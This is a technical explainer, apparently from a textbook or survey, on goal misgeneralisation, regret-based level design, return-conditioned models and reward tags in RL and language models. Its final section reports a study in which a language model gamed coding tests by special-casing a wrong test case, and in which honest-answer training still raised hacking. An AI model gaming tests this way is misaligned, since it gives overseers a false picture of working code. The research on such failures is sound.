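Brown and Young made agents choose between objects that had never been alternatives in training, so neither choice was wrong. Usually, though, the designer intends a particular choice. An agent may learn a proxy goal, which produces nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal in training but different behaviour elsewhere. If the agent keeps its skills in a new situation and uses them to pursue the proxy, the failure is goal misgeneralisation.

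*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes goal misgeneralisation from specification gaming, in which the reward itself is wrong. When a goal misgeneralises, every reward during training can be right, but more than one goal fits them all.

### The agent that ran past the coin

The standard example uses CoinRun, a video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced to test how well agents cope with new levels. The agent starts at the far left, and a coin lies at the far right, behind obstacles and monsters. Hitting either ends the level. The coin is the only reward and is always worth the same amount.

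In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues trained PPO agents on 100,000 such levels, with a reward of 10 for the coin. They then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged the monsters, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

A larger reward for the coin would not have solved this, because in the training levels an agent that seeks the coin and an agent that runs to the end of the level collect the same reward, whatever its size.

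The share of coins that such an agent collects is a misleading measure of its goal, because many coins lie in its path. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) found that a trained agent in *CoinRun* collected the moved coin in 59.1 per cent of levels. A simple program that only moved and jumped to the right collected it in 55.5 per cent, and the trained agent may have done slightly better because it avoided monsters. When Shah and colleagues repeated the original experiment, their agents earned almost the same reward with an invisible coin as with a visible one. Langosco and colleagues' agents missed the coin somewhat less often than expected from their invisible-coin baseline, so the coin may have influenced them slightly.

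"Reach the end" is also only a rough description of what the network had learned, since its policy had learned something like "move right" and its critic something like "be next to the wall". Langosco and colleagues tested the critic on 950 images from different parts of the levels. It gave high values to the end of a level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent walked through and kept going right in all 114 cases in which it got that far.

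Placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels made agents far less likely to miss it and run to the end, and raising that share helped further. Shah and colleagues instead spread the coins evenly over the last fifth of every training level, and their agents then collected coins anywhere in a level.

This remedy does not always work so easily. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents in mazes with cheese in the upper right corner. Placing the cheese at random within a region around the corner improved results, but agents kept using the location as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large.

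### Levels that distinguish the two goals

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, developed a theory of how many such levels training needs. Let $\theta$ be a level, meaning one configuration of the environment, such as a particular maze. Let $R$ be the true goal, $\tilde R$ the proxy, and $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ the expected return of policy $\pi$ in that level under goal $R$. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal:

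$$\arg\max_\pi V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta)\subseteq\arg\max_\pi V^{R}(\pi;\theta).$$

A level is $C$-distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy falls more than $C$ short of the best true return:

$$V^{R}(\pi;\theta)<\max_{\pi'}V^{R}(\pi';\theta)-C.$$

Suppose a mouse is meant to find cheese but learns the proxy goal of running to the corner. A maze with cheese in the corner is a non-distinguishing level, because running to the corner also gets the cheese. A maze with cheese elsewhere usually distinguishes the two goals, because a mouse that runs to the corner and stays there gets no reward. Rewards of any size in non-distinguishing levels can never count against an agent that pursues the proxy goal perfectly.

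Suppose a share $\alpha$ of the training levels is $C$-distinguishing, and this share rises to $\beta$ among the levels the agent meets after training. Training is imperfect, so the theory assumes only that it finds a policy whose average return is within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the best.

Theorem 1 concerns goals whose returns lie between 0 and 1. It states that if $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, some policy is perfect at pursuing the proxy after training and also satisfies

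$$V^R(\pi;\text{training})\ge\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\text{training})-\varepsilon,$$

$$V^R(\pi;\text{deployment})<\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\text{deployment})-\beta C.$$

The proof constructs a policy that pursues the proxy in every level. This policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in distinguishing levels, so its average loss in training is at most $\alpha$, which is within the tolerance. After training, it loses more than $C$ in a share $\beta$ of levels.

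For example, let $\alpha$ be 0.5 per cent and $\varepsilon$ be 1 per cent. Suppose the best policy earns 1 in every level, and the proxy policy earns 1 in ordinary levels and nothing in distinguishing ones. In training the proxy policy averages 0.995, which is within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy's average, so it counts as nearly optimal. If 90 per cent of later levels are distinguishing, its average falls to 0.1.

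The theorem shows that a policy with the wrong goal can count as a good solution. Whether training finds that policy depends on which features the network learns most easily, which the theorem does not model. The tolerance is also a simplification, because gradient training does not stop once the loss is below some $\varepsilon$, and rare levels keep producing updates.

### Share times stake

The proxy policy's average loss is the share of distinguishing levels multiplied by the reward at stake in them. Similarly, in the two-cue task, an agent that follows cue 1 loses little reward because little is available in the situation where doing so fails.

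This suggests a remedy that Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not study. If succeeding in a distinguishing level earned a reward of 10 instead of 1, the best policy would average 1.045 and the proxy policy would still average 0.995. The loss would rise from 0.5 to 5 per cent of an ordinary level's reward, above the tolerance of 1 per cent. Multiplying the reward for these levels by anything more than two would be enough to exceed the tolerance.

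The calculation assumes that the tolerance stays at 0.01 in the original units. But Theorem 1 requires returns between 0 and 1, so all rewards must first be divided by ten. The loss is then 0.005 again, which is below the tolerance of $\varepsilon=0.01$, so the theorem still permits the proxy policy. Larger rewards therefore help only if the shortfall left after training does not grow in proportion to the largest reward. No experiment described here tests this, because the coin was always worth 10 and the cheese always 1.

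### Minimax expected regret

The alternative that Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose changes which levels the agent trains on. It relies on regret, the difference between the best possible return in a level and the return that the policy gets:

$$G^R(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\theta)-V^R(\pi;\theta).$$

Ordinary training maximises the average return over a fixed mixture of levels. Minimax expected regret instead seeks the policy whose regret is smallest under the worst mixture $\Lambda$ for that policy:

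$$\min_\pi\max_\Lambda G^R(\pi;\Lambda).$$

In practice, a second program, the adversary, keeps choosing levels where the current policy has high regret, and the agent trains on those. The proxy policy in the example has an average regret of 0.005 on the original mixture, but the adversary can choose a mixture of only distinguishing levels, where the policy's regret is 1.

Theorem 2 states that if a policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax optimum, its average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible on any mixture of levels it meets after training. This is because its regret on the new mixture cannot exceed its regret on the worst mixture, which is at most $\varepsilon$ above the minimum. That minimum is zero, because a policy that can see which level it is in could act perfectly in all of them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that a policy within $\varepsilon$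 of the best on every possible mixture must be within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax optimum.

The guarantee weakens when the agent can't see everything relevant. Suppose two levels look identical but require opposite actions, and the right action earns 1. Every policy then has a regret of at least 0.5 in one of them. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, point out that once an agent reaches this minimum, the adversary selects only levels where regret cannot fall further. Learning stagnates even if the agent could still improve in other levels. They propose a refined objective to deal with this.

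Having the adversary choose the levels with the lowest return fails because some levels are impossible. In a maze with walled-off cheese, every policy has a return of zero, so this method favours the maze even though its regret is also zero. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested selection for low return in the cheese-in-the-corner task. In most settings, about 80 per cent of the stored levels were unsolvable. The agents performed poorly even in ordinary levels, probably because they seldom received any reward during training.

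### Tests in three mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues used PPO to compare these kinds of training in three simulated mazes. In the first, a mouse has to reach cheese that is usually in the top left corner. In the second, the cheese is usually on a dish, and the proxy is to reach the dish. The third rewards the mouse for opening chests, which requires keys. Most training levels have three keys and ten chests, while the distinguishing levels have ten keys and three chests, so a mouse that has learned to collect keys wastes time on keys it does not need.

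The share of distinguishing levels ranged from 0.001 to 10 per cent, with additional runs at 0 and 100. There were three training methods:

- Domain randomisation draws levels from the fixed mixture. It stands for ordinary training.
- Robust prioritised level replay (PLR) stores up to 4,096 levels. It alternates between drawing new levels to estimate their regret and training the agent on stored ones, and it keeps those with the highest regret.
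- ACCEL does the same but also makes altered copies of stored levels, for instance by moving walls or the mouse's starting point. In the main experiments these edits could multiply distinguishing levels but could not turn an ordinary level into one.

PLR and ACCEL both require a value for the best possible return in a level. The researchers tried both a practical estimate (the highest return the agent had achieved in that level) and an exact value computed from the map.

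| Task | Fixed mixture avoids the proxy from about | Regret-based training |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | 10% distinguishing levels | All versions succeed at 1%, some at lower shares |
| Cheese on a dish | 1% | Most versions do better than the fixed mixture at lower shares |
| Keys and chests | 10% | Succeeds at lower shares with exact regret, but ACCEL with estimated regret does worse than the fixed mixture |

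Below these shares, agents trained on the fixed mixture still did well in ordinary levels but pursued the proxy in distinguishing ones, so a lack of skill did not cause their failures. ACCEL with exact regret was the most reliable combination and avoided most of the problem in all three tasks at every share above zero.

These thresholds depend on how conspicuous the dish is to the network. Abdel Sadek and colleagues marked the dish in six of the network's nine input channels and the cheese in one. When the dish had only one channel, even the fixed mixture was fairly robust at small shares. This fits the earlier evidence that the features a network learns most easily dominate its behaviour.

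Longer training helped a little. In the dish task with 0.1 per cent distinguishing levels, agents trained on the fixed mixture gradually stopped pursuing the dish after 200 million steps. With smaller shares of distinguishing levels, they still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million. One reason may be that they had little relevant experience. At a share of 0.001 per cent, only about 2,000 of 200 million steps are in distinguishing levels.

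### Where regret-based training failed

Theorem 2 holds for every share of distinguishing levels, including zero, but it assumes an adversary that can choose any level, whereas PLR can replay only levels it has already drawn. As distinguishing levels became rarer, PLR and ACCEL both stored fewer of them, and all but the strongest combination failed before the share reached zero. At zero, the edits used in the main experiments had no distinguishing levels to copy. When the researchers allowed ACCEL to move the cheese anywhere or swap the numbers of keys and chests, it filled its store with distinguishing levels even when the share was zero.

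The failure in the keys-and-chests task comes instead from underestimating regret. Chests are scarce, so the agent is unlikely to get a high return by chance, and the best return it has achieved on a level may be well below the best possible. Suppose the mouse could open three chests in a level but has never opened more than one there. If it now opens one every time, its estimated regret is zero, although its true regret is 2 (ignoring discounting). The adversary then discards a level that the agent badly needs to train on. This bias affected ACCEL more than PLR, apparently because ACCEL has more freedom to alter levels, so wrong estimates could misdirect it further.

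Success also varied within a task. Maps of performance by cheese position showed blind spots where an otherwise robust mouse failed to get the cheese.

### Three ways to make rare situations count

A designer who worries that an agent will learn a proxy goal can train it on more levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal, give more reward for success in them, or use regret to select them. Adding levels is the simplest option and has the best experimental support. It did little harm to ordinary performance in the mazes, except in the keys-and-chests task when the agent trained on no ordinary levels. But to produce these levels, the designer has to guess which variations matter or vary the environment broadly, and outside a simulator unusual situations may be expensive or dangerous to stage.

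Larger rewards require no additional levels, but they make training noisier. In the example with a share of 0.5 per cent, a batch of 256 levels (the number that Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran in parallel) contains 1.3 distinguishing levels on average, and 28 per cent of batches contain none. Raising the share to 5 per cent increases the average to 12.8, and almost every batch contains at least one. The number per batch then typically varies by 27 per cent around its average, compared with 88 per cent before. Multiplying the reward by ten increases the average push from these levels just as much, but it does so by making each push ten times as large, so 28 per cent of batches still contain none and the variation remains 88 per cent. Limiting the size of each update, or clipping and rescaling rewards, could also remove some or all of the intended difference.

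A more basic limit is that the size of a reward matters only if the agent earns it. A tenfold reward for cheese elsewhere has no effect on a mouse that always runs to the corner. Even a reward the agent does earn may reinforce the wrong behaviour. If the CoinRun agent runs into a randomly placed coin on its way right, a tenfold reward also strengthens its tendency to run right. Training on more levels at least gives the agent more chances to find a coin off its usual path.

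Selecting levels by regret doesn't require knowing the proxy in advance, but it takes more computation because estimating regret requires extra episodes. In the two cheese tasks, a training run took about 80 minutes, twice as long as with the fixed mixture. The method also depends on a good estimate of the best possible return and some way to reach the relevant levels.

All three approaches need a correct reward in the rare situations, where designers are most likely to have made mistakes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume the reward is reliable there but acknowledge that real reward functions may not be. A faulty reward does more damage when it is ten times as large or when the faulty level appears ten times as often. Selecting levels by regret could do even more damage. If a level gives a high reward for something the designer did not intend, an agent that behaves as intended has high regret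 there. An adversary whose regret estimates reflect the high return will keep choosing that level until the agent learns to exploit the fault.

When no trustworthy reward exists for new situations, information about the intended goal has to come from another source. Armstrong and colleagues let their CoinRun agent explore 50 levels with moved coins, without reward. A proprietary algorithm then compared these levels with the training data and proposed two reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person looked at one image for each reward function and picked the coin. After further training on that reward, the agent collected the coin in 71.7 per cent of levels, compared with 59.1 per cent for the standard agent. An agent trained on the average of the two rewards, with no human choice, collected it in 65.4 per cent.

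An agent can also ask an expert for help when it is uncertain. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), from CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley, reports that this mostly works, although current methods have substantial weaknesses.

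## Sequence models that take the desired return as input

Most of the methods described so far use reward to set the size or direction of an update. Some systems instead give the model the return as an input. The model learns to imitate recorded episodes, both good and bad, each labelled with the return it earned. After training, the user supplies a high return, and the model produces the kind of behaviour that went with high returns in the recordings.

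The approach suits offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't try anything out for itself.

### How the Decision Transformer works

The best-known version comes from Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*. It uses a transformer, the type of network behind language models, which predicts each item in a sequence from the items before it. The method has four steps:

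1. For each step of a recorded episode, add up the rewards from that step to the end, without discounting. The sum is the return-to-go. Rewards of 2, 0 and 3 give returns-to-go of 5, 3 and 3.
2. Write the episode as the sequence $\hat R_1, s_1, a_1, \hat R_2, s_2, a_2, \dots$ of returns-to-go, states and actions. A small layer for each kind of item turns it into a token, here a vector of fixed length, and adds a marker for the time step.
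3. Train the network to predict each action from the tokens before it. On most tasks it sees the last 20 to 50 steps.
4. To act, start with a target return and the first state. After each action, subtract the reward received from the target. If the user requests 5 and the first action earns 2, the next token is 3.

For a choice among separate actions, the training loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{\text{episodes}}\sum_t \log\pi_\theta(a_t \mid \hat R_t, s_t, \text{earlier tokens}).$$

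The training loss doesn't weight the log-probability by reward or advantage, so an episode with a return of 0 counts as much as one with a return of 100. The return is only an input that indicates which kind of episode the network is imitating. Training therefore doesn't in itself push the network toward high returns. Chen and colleagues varied the return they requested from the same network and found that the achieved return rose and fell with it, almost exactly in Pong and two simulated walking tasks.

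The timing of rewards also matters less. The researchers moved all the reward in a simulated hopping task to the end of each episode, which leaves the first return-to-go unchanged. On a dataset that mixes expert and mediocre episodes, the Decision Transformer's score went from 107.6 to 107.3 (an expert scores 100). The score of conservative Q-learning (CQL), an offline method that learns values, fell from 111.0 to 9.0.

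A simpler way to use the same recordings is to imitate only the best of them. When data was plentiful, this worked as well as the Decision Transformer. Imitating the top 10 per cent averaged 56.7 across several robot-control datasets, compared with 56.1 for the Decision Transformer. It did much worse when data was scarce, scoring 28.5 in Breakout against the Decision Transformer's 267.5, on a scale where 100 is a professional player's score. The network apparently learned something useful about the game from the low-return episodes, although in one of the four Atari games, imitating everything without return tokens did slightly better than the Decision Transformer.

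### Reward size as a description

Imitating all recordings equally removes situation A's tenfold influence on learning in the two-cue task, but the size of the reward still matters because it is now part of the input. Suppose the agent learns from recordings of random play and has separate cue weights for each return value. All recordings marked 10 come from A, where both cues point to the correct action, so both weights for that return grow equally. If the user requests 10 in situation B, where the cues contradict each other, their effects cancel and the agent chooses at random. A request for 1 in B works because every recording marked 1 comes from B.

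If success is marked as 1 in both situations, the recordings marked 1 include both, so the misleading cue gains no weight and the agent acts correctly everywhere. A real network shares weights between return values, so how it responds to a requested return of 10 in B would depend on how it extrapolates.

### A gamble that conditioning gets wrong

A high return can also come from luck. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, give an example with three actions that appear equally often in the recordings. The safe action always gives a reward of 1. The gamble gives 1 half the time and −6 on average the other half, so its mean reward is −2.5. The third action never gives exactly 1, so it can be ignored when the user requests a return of 1.

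With unlimited data, a return-conditioned model learns the probability of each action among the episodes that reached the requested return $g$. By Bayes' rule,

$$\pi(a\mid s,g) = \pi_{\text{data}}(a\mid s)\,\frac{P(g\mid s,a)}{P(g\mid s)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{data}}$ is the policy that produced the recordings. The safe action accounts for $\tfrac13\times1=\tfrac13$ of all episodes, all with a return of 1. The winning gambles account for $\tfrac13\times\tfrac12=\tfrac16$. When the user requests 1, the model therefore gambles a third of the time and averages

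$$\tfrac13\times(-2.5)+\tfrac23\times1=-0.17,$$

although the safe action would have delivered the requested return every time. The result also depends on who made the recordings. If they contained the gamble nine times out of ten and the safe action otherwise, the model would gamble 82 per cent of the time and average −1.86.

More recordings don't help, because the formula already assumes unlimited data. The lost gambles have a different return, so they don't affect what the model does when the user requests a return of 1. They would affect a policy gradient, because its average update depends on each action's mean reward. Imitating every recording with a weight of $e^r$ would give large losses almost no influence. If every lost gamble has a reward of −6, the average weight is 1.36 for the gamble and 2.72 for the safe action, so the model again gambles a third of the time.

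### When conditioning is guaranteed to work

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, proved that the method succeeds under three conditions:

- From every starting state, at least a share $\alpha$ of the recorded episodes achieve the requested return.
- At each step, the environment departs from its usual response with probability at most $\varepsilon$.
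- The target falls by exactly the reward received, as in the Decision Transformer.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and episodes of $H$ steps, the average return then falls short of the request by at most

$$\varepsilon\left(\frac1\alpha+2\right)H^2.$$

In an environment without randomness, $\varepsilon$ is zero and the model achieves the return the user requests. If the user requests the best possible return and the recordings contain it, the policy is optimal. The guarantee weakens quickly when the environment is random. With $\varepsilon=0.001$, $\alpha=0.01$ and ten steps, the bound is 10.2, which is uninformative because no return can exceed 10.

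The failures can be as bad as the bound suggests. Suppose the recordings contain two actions equally often, one that always returns 0.99 and one that returns 1 with a probability of 1 per cent and 0 otherwise. A model asked for a return of 1 always chooses the second action and averages 0.01. Asking for 0.99 would solve this, but in some cases no request works. Suppose a good action returns 1 with a probability of 99 per cent but makes up only 1 per cent of the recordings, while a bad action returns 1 with a probability of 1 per cent and makes up the other 99 per cent. A model asked for 1 then chooses each action half the time, and the only other return in the recordings is 0.

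Even in a deterministic environment, the method may need an enormous amount of data. In another of the paper's examples, the better first action leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 for a move chosen 10 per cent of the time in the recordings. The worse one leads to a state that gives 0.5 for a move chosen half the time. The better route reaches a total of 5 with a probability of about $0.1^5$, and the worse route with a probability of about $0.5^{10}$, which is 98 times as high. Requesting a total of 5 therefore favours the worse route. The better route is favoured only when the requested total is above half the maximum, and in a 20-step task roughly one episode in ten billion reaches such a total.

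Value learning avoids this problem because it works with single steps and can combine the good start of one episode with the good ending of another. Return conditioning can't do this in general, as Brandfonbrener and colleagues show, but it sometimes does. Chen and colleagues trained a model on random walks through a graph of 20 nodes, and 15.8 per cent of the paths it generated combined pieces of different walks. The model generated its own target returns, using a rule that favoured short paths.

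### A correction for luck

Paster and colleagues' correction, ESPER, replaces each episode's return with the average return of episodes in which the agent behaved similarly. A network first sorts the episodes into clusters. It is trained to make the clusters help predict the agent's actions but not the environment's responses, so that a cluster can reflect what the agent did but not whether it was lucky. ESPER then trains a Decision Transformer on the clusters' average returns. In the gambling task, clusters that match the actions give won and lost gambles the same average return, −2.5, so requesting a return of 1 leads only to the safe action.

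The researchers tested ESPER on this gamble and on two games. In Connect Four, the opponent fails to play in the rightmost column a fifth of the time, and the recordings include a player that always plays there. In the sliding puzzle 2048, the agent earns 1 for making a tile worth 128. The table gives the best average return for each method over three runs, out of a maximum of 1.

| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
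|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

According to the paper's text, the Decision Transformer's best return in Connect Four was only 0.2, so that entry is doubtful. In a separate test, going from 5 per cent of a dataset to all 5 million steps didn't improve the return-conditioned agent, which confirmed that a lack of data wasn't limiting it. However, ESPER needs a good model of the environment, and its adversarial training can be sensitive to settings.

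### Requests above the best recording

Users often want better behaviour than the recordings contain, so they request a return that no episode reached. Chen and colleagues requested about five times the highest recorded return in two Atari games, and report that in one, Seaquest, they could prompt the model to score higher than the best recorded episode. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) reports that users still generally set the first target above the theoretical maximum. Training does not determine how the model responds to such a request, so *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes it as asking the model to extrapolate.

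Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compared the Decision Transformer with RvS, a plain network that receives only the current state and the desired average reward. On recordings of mostly poor walking, RvS performed worse and worse as the requested reward rose beyond what the data contained, while the Decision Transformer's performance stayed steady. They suspected that the transformer was robust to extreme requests because it could ignore an unusual return token and still read the state from a separate token. When they merged the two tokens into one, its performance also dropped quickly. This result supports their explanation, although a network could learn to ignore part of a merged token too.

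Their remedy is to sample high-return episodes more often and, for RvS, to add random amounts to the returns of the best episodes while keeping the recorded actions as the targets. Requesting a very high return then leads to the best recorded behaviour. The changes raised performance on walking tasks by 18 per cent for RvS and 8 per cent for the Decision Transformer.

The scale of the return token affects whether the network can respond to it. In Chen and colleagues' Atari version, each token passes through tanh, which levels off at 1. With a weight of 0.01, returns of 1,000 and 2,000 both give almost exactly 1, so the network receives nearly identical inputs. After division by 100,000, they give 0.0001 and 0.0002, which the other tokens easily outweigh. Designers therefore choose a divisor for each task. *Elastic Decision Transformer* (2023) takes these divisors from the original code and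 also sorts returns into 60 bands.

*RvS* (2021) averages the return over the steps left in a maximum-length episode, even if the agent fails early, and reports that this was important. If a robot earns 3 per step but falls after 10 of 1,000 steps, dividing its return by the 10 steps it completed gives an average of 3, the same as for a robot that never falls, while dividing by 1,000 gives 0.03.

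### Reward tokens in Quark

Language models need less protection from luck when a program scores finished text, because the same text always gets the same score. *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) used this setting to make GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, less toxic. Quark repeats three steps. First, the model writes continuations of given prompts, and a classifier scores them. Second, Quark sorts all continuations so far into five equal groups by score and gives each group its own reward token. Third, the model trains on all five groups, with the group's token placed before each text and a KL penalty that keeps the model close to the original. New continuations always start from the best group's token, so the pool improves over time.

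Quark sorts continuations by reward rank, so changes that preserve the order of the rewards, such as multiplying them all by ten, have no effect. However, it ranks continuations from all prompts together. Most continuations of a prompt that tends to provoke insults will fall in the lower groups, so the token partly reflects the prompt as well as the quality of the continuation.

The table shows how often at least one of 25 continuations was toxic. The story prompts come from a creative-writing dataset that Quark wasn't trained on.

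| Model | Test prompts like those in training (%) | Story prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before training | 52.0 | 61.0 |
| PPO | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| Quark | 3.5 | 1.8 |

The improvement carried over to the new prompts, but it was measured with the same classifier that supplied the reward. When human judges compared Quark with PPO on the first set of prompts, they chose each as less toxic 12 per cent of the time. On the story prompts, they chose Quark 15 per cent of the time and PPO 8 per cent.

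Lu and colleagues also trained a version on the best group alone. The rate of toxic output on validation prompts fell from 3.5 to 1.4 per cent, but the text became less fluent and much more repetitive. They suspect the model overfitted to the few texts in that group. Training on the worse groups as well apparently preserved its general language ability.

### Good and bad tags in pretraining

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, applied the idea from the first step of training. They trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens and tried to reduce toxic text, personal information and Python code that breaks a style guide. In conditional training, a program scores each sentence or line and puts a "good" or "bad" tag in front of it. After training, the user starts the text with "good". The researchers compared this with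 standard pretraining and with several other ways to use the same scores, which differ in what a bad example does to the model:

| Method | Effect of a bad example |
|---|---|
| Filtering | None, because training leaves the document out |
| Reward-weighted regression | The model still imitates it, but with a smaller weight |
| Unlikelihood training | Each of its tokens becomes less probable |
| Conditional training | The model imitates it in full, after a "bad" tag |

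Reward-weighted regression multiplies the log-probability of each segment by $e^{R/\beta}$. For toxicity, $R$ is minus the estimated probability that the sentence is toxic. The most toxic sentence has 37 per cent of the weight of a harmless one when $\beta=1$, but less than 0.01 per cent when $\beta=0.1$, which is almost the same as removing it from the training data. No value of $\beta$ makes the model avoid toxic sentences. Unlikelihood training does, but it also lowers the probability of every harmless word in them.

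Conditional training lowered the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Filtering was the best or second-best method on all three tasks and beat conditional training on code style. But on the personal information and code tasks, filtering moved the model furthest from GPT-3, and the researchers used closeness to GPT-3 as a proxy for general ability. Reward-weighted regression, and a version that subtracts a learned baseline, improved the scores only slightly and significantly reduced general ability. Conditional training roughly matched standard pretraining on language tests, but it did no better than filtering or the two weighted methods on a programming test.

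Tagging from the start of pretraining also helped. The average score on personal information was 0.0013 with tags throughout, 0.0018 with tags only in the second half, and 0.0023 with tags only in the last tenth. In another test, a second language model searched for prompts that provoke bad output. After ten rounds, the tagged models did up to ten times better than the standard ones on toxicity and personal information. But their scores worsened with every round, so tagging had not made them safe against a determined adversary.

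### Tags or filters

Newer work supports keeping lower-quality text, at least when the aim is a more capable model. *Introspective X Training* (2026) compared models trained on text of all quality levels with models trained on only the best text, both with quality tags. Keeping the weaker text consistently helped, and it helped more as computation increased. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) studied untagged data and found that models benefited more from an unfiltered collection as they grew to a billion parameters. A model with 15 million parameters seemed unlikely ever to do as well on the unfiltered collection as on most of the filtered sets.

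Filtering works better than conditioning when the aim is to remove an ability. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from pretraining as a test case. The effect grew with model size, and for their largest models it was equivalent to slowing learning in medicine 7,000-fold. A conditional model keeps the unwanted ability, and anyone who can supply its "bad" tag can bring it out. Lu and colleagues suggest deleting the parameters for the worst reward tokens before releasing a model, but they acknowledge this would only reduce the problem.

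A tag can also serve as a warning during generation. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) scatters a special tag through unsafe training text, so the model learns to predict the tag where such text is likely. A search program can then drop any continuation that makes the tag probable. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) found that this search worked best when the safety measures, including the tag, started at the beginning of pretraining. With ordinary generation, models were safest when the measures started in the middle.

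Designers have to choose their tags before training, and adding another later means retraining from scratch. *Steerable by Design* (2026) tries to avoid this by giving a 3-billion-parameter model a broad vocabulary of 844 tags. The tags combine 7,208 features that an automatic method found inside another language model, so users can steer towards or away from properties that nobody chose in advance.

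### Advantage tags in robotics

Robot training has largely replaced the requested return with a label for the advantage. The robotics company Physical Intelligence did this in $\pi^*_{0.6}$ (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), a large model that folds laundry, assembles boxes and makes espresso. The company first trained a value network to predict how long a task will take to complete. It then used the network to label each recorded action as better or worse than a threshold, and trained the robot's policy on all the recordings with this label as an extra input. *DistAL* (2026) follows the same design. It adds the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" to the instruction and sets the threshold so that 30 per cent of the labels are positive.

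Amin and colleagues chose tags because policy gradients need the log-probability of an action, which their type of network doesn't readily provide, and because weighted imitation would discard much of the data. On some of the hardest tasks, their full method more than doubled the number completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The design also avoids two of the Decision Transformer's weaknesses. A tag with two values can't take a value outside the training data, and the value network averages over luck later in an episode. But the tag no longer shows how much better an action was.

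Zhou and Levine (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance*, found that policies mostly ignored tags that carry the size of the advantage. Replacing the true advantages with random ones barely changed the direction of the training updates. Requesting a high advantage instead of a low one changed the robot's actions less than half as much as changing the random noise from which the policy generates each action. A transformer had the same problem. The behaviour that made the Decision Transformer robust to extreme requests can therefore also prevent conditioning from working.

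Conditioning also aims at the wrong target, since a request for an advantage of 1 discourages an action with an advantage of 2 as much as one with an advantage of 0. Zhou and Levine's solution compares two requests, a high one $y_+$ and a low one $y_-$. Let $A$ be the true advantage of action $a$, and assume that the labels scatter around it with variance $\sigma^2$. Then, up to terms that don't depend on the action,

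$$\log\pi(a\mid s,y_+)-\log\pi(a\mid s,y_-) = \frac{(y_--A)^2-(y_+-A)^2}{2\sigma^2} = \frac{(y_+-y_-)\,A}{\sigma^2}.$$

The squares of $A$ cancel, so the difference keeps rising with the advantage instead of peaking at a requested value. Adding $w$ times this difference to the log-probability of the policy without a request gives

$$\pi(a\mid s)\,\exp\frac{w\,(y_+-y_-)\,A}{\sigma^2},$$

which has the same form as the best policy under a KL penalty, so the scale of the advantages matters here in the same way.

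To make the network respond to the request, Zhou and Levine train a separate part of it to learn only what the advantage changes. They also add imagined actions with estimated advantages to the training data. The complete method outperformed earlier offline methods on 26 long simulated tasks with sparse rewards.

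## What reward-trained language models carry into new situations

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a reward for the answer affects both. With $x$ the prompt, $c$ the reasoning, $a$ the answer and $\hat A$ the advantage, the update is

$$\hat A\,\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(c\mid x)+\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a\mid x,c)\big].$$

A positive advantage makes both the answer and the reasoning that led to it more likely after similar prompts, even if the grader checks only the answer. The model may therefore bring to a new task the answer, the way of thinking that produced it, or a habit of working out what the grader rewards. The dispute over whether policies want reward is about the last of these.

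### Honest answers with suspicious reasoning

Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, tried to produce a cheating model from honest answers alone. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, coding problems with some test cases, one of them wrong. A program can pass the wrong test only by treating that input as a special case, which they counted as a hack. They used a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's request, to tell the model to pass the tests even if this took special-casing. With this prompt, the model hacked 28 per cent of the time.

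The researchers then built a training set without hacks. They sampled ten answers per problem, used a second model to discard hacks, and removed two or three more by hand, which left 146 examples. They trained one copy of the model on these examples with the original system prompt, which encouraged hacking, and another on the same answers with that encouragement removed. They call this change of prompt recontextualisation.

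On new problems of the same kind, the first copy hacked less than before training, while the second hacked significantly more, nearly as much as a model trained only on hacks. A reader pointed out that this last comparison is not quite fair, because the model trained on hacks had seen the leading prompt in every example, so its hacking may have stayed tied to that prompt.

Half of the reasoning traces that accompanied the honest answers mentioned test cases, 32 per cent included an intention to pass them, and 20 per cent included a note that a test case was wrong. One trace included discussion of a workaround for the wrong tests, followed by a correct function.

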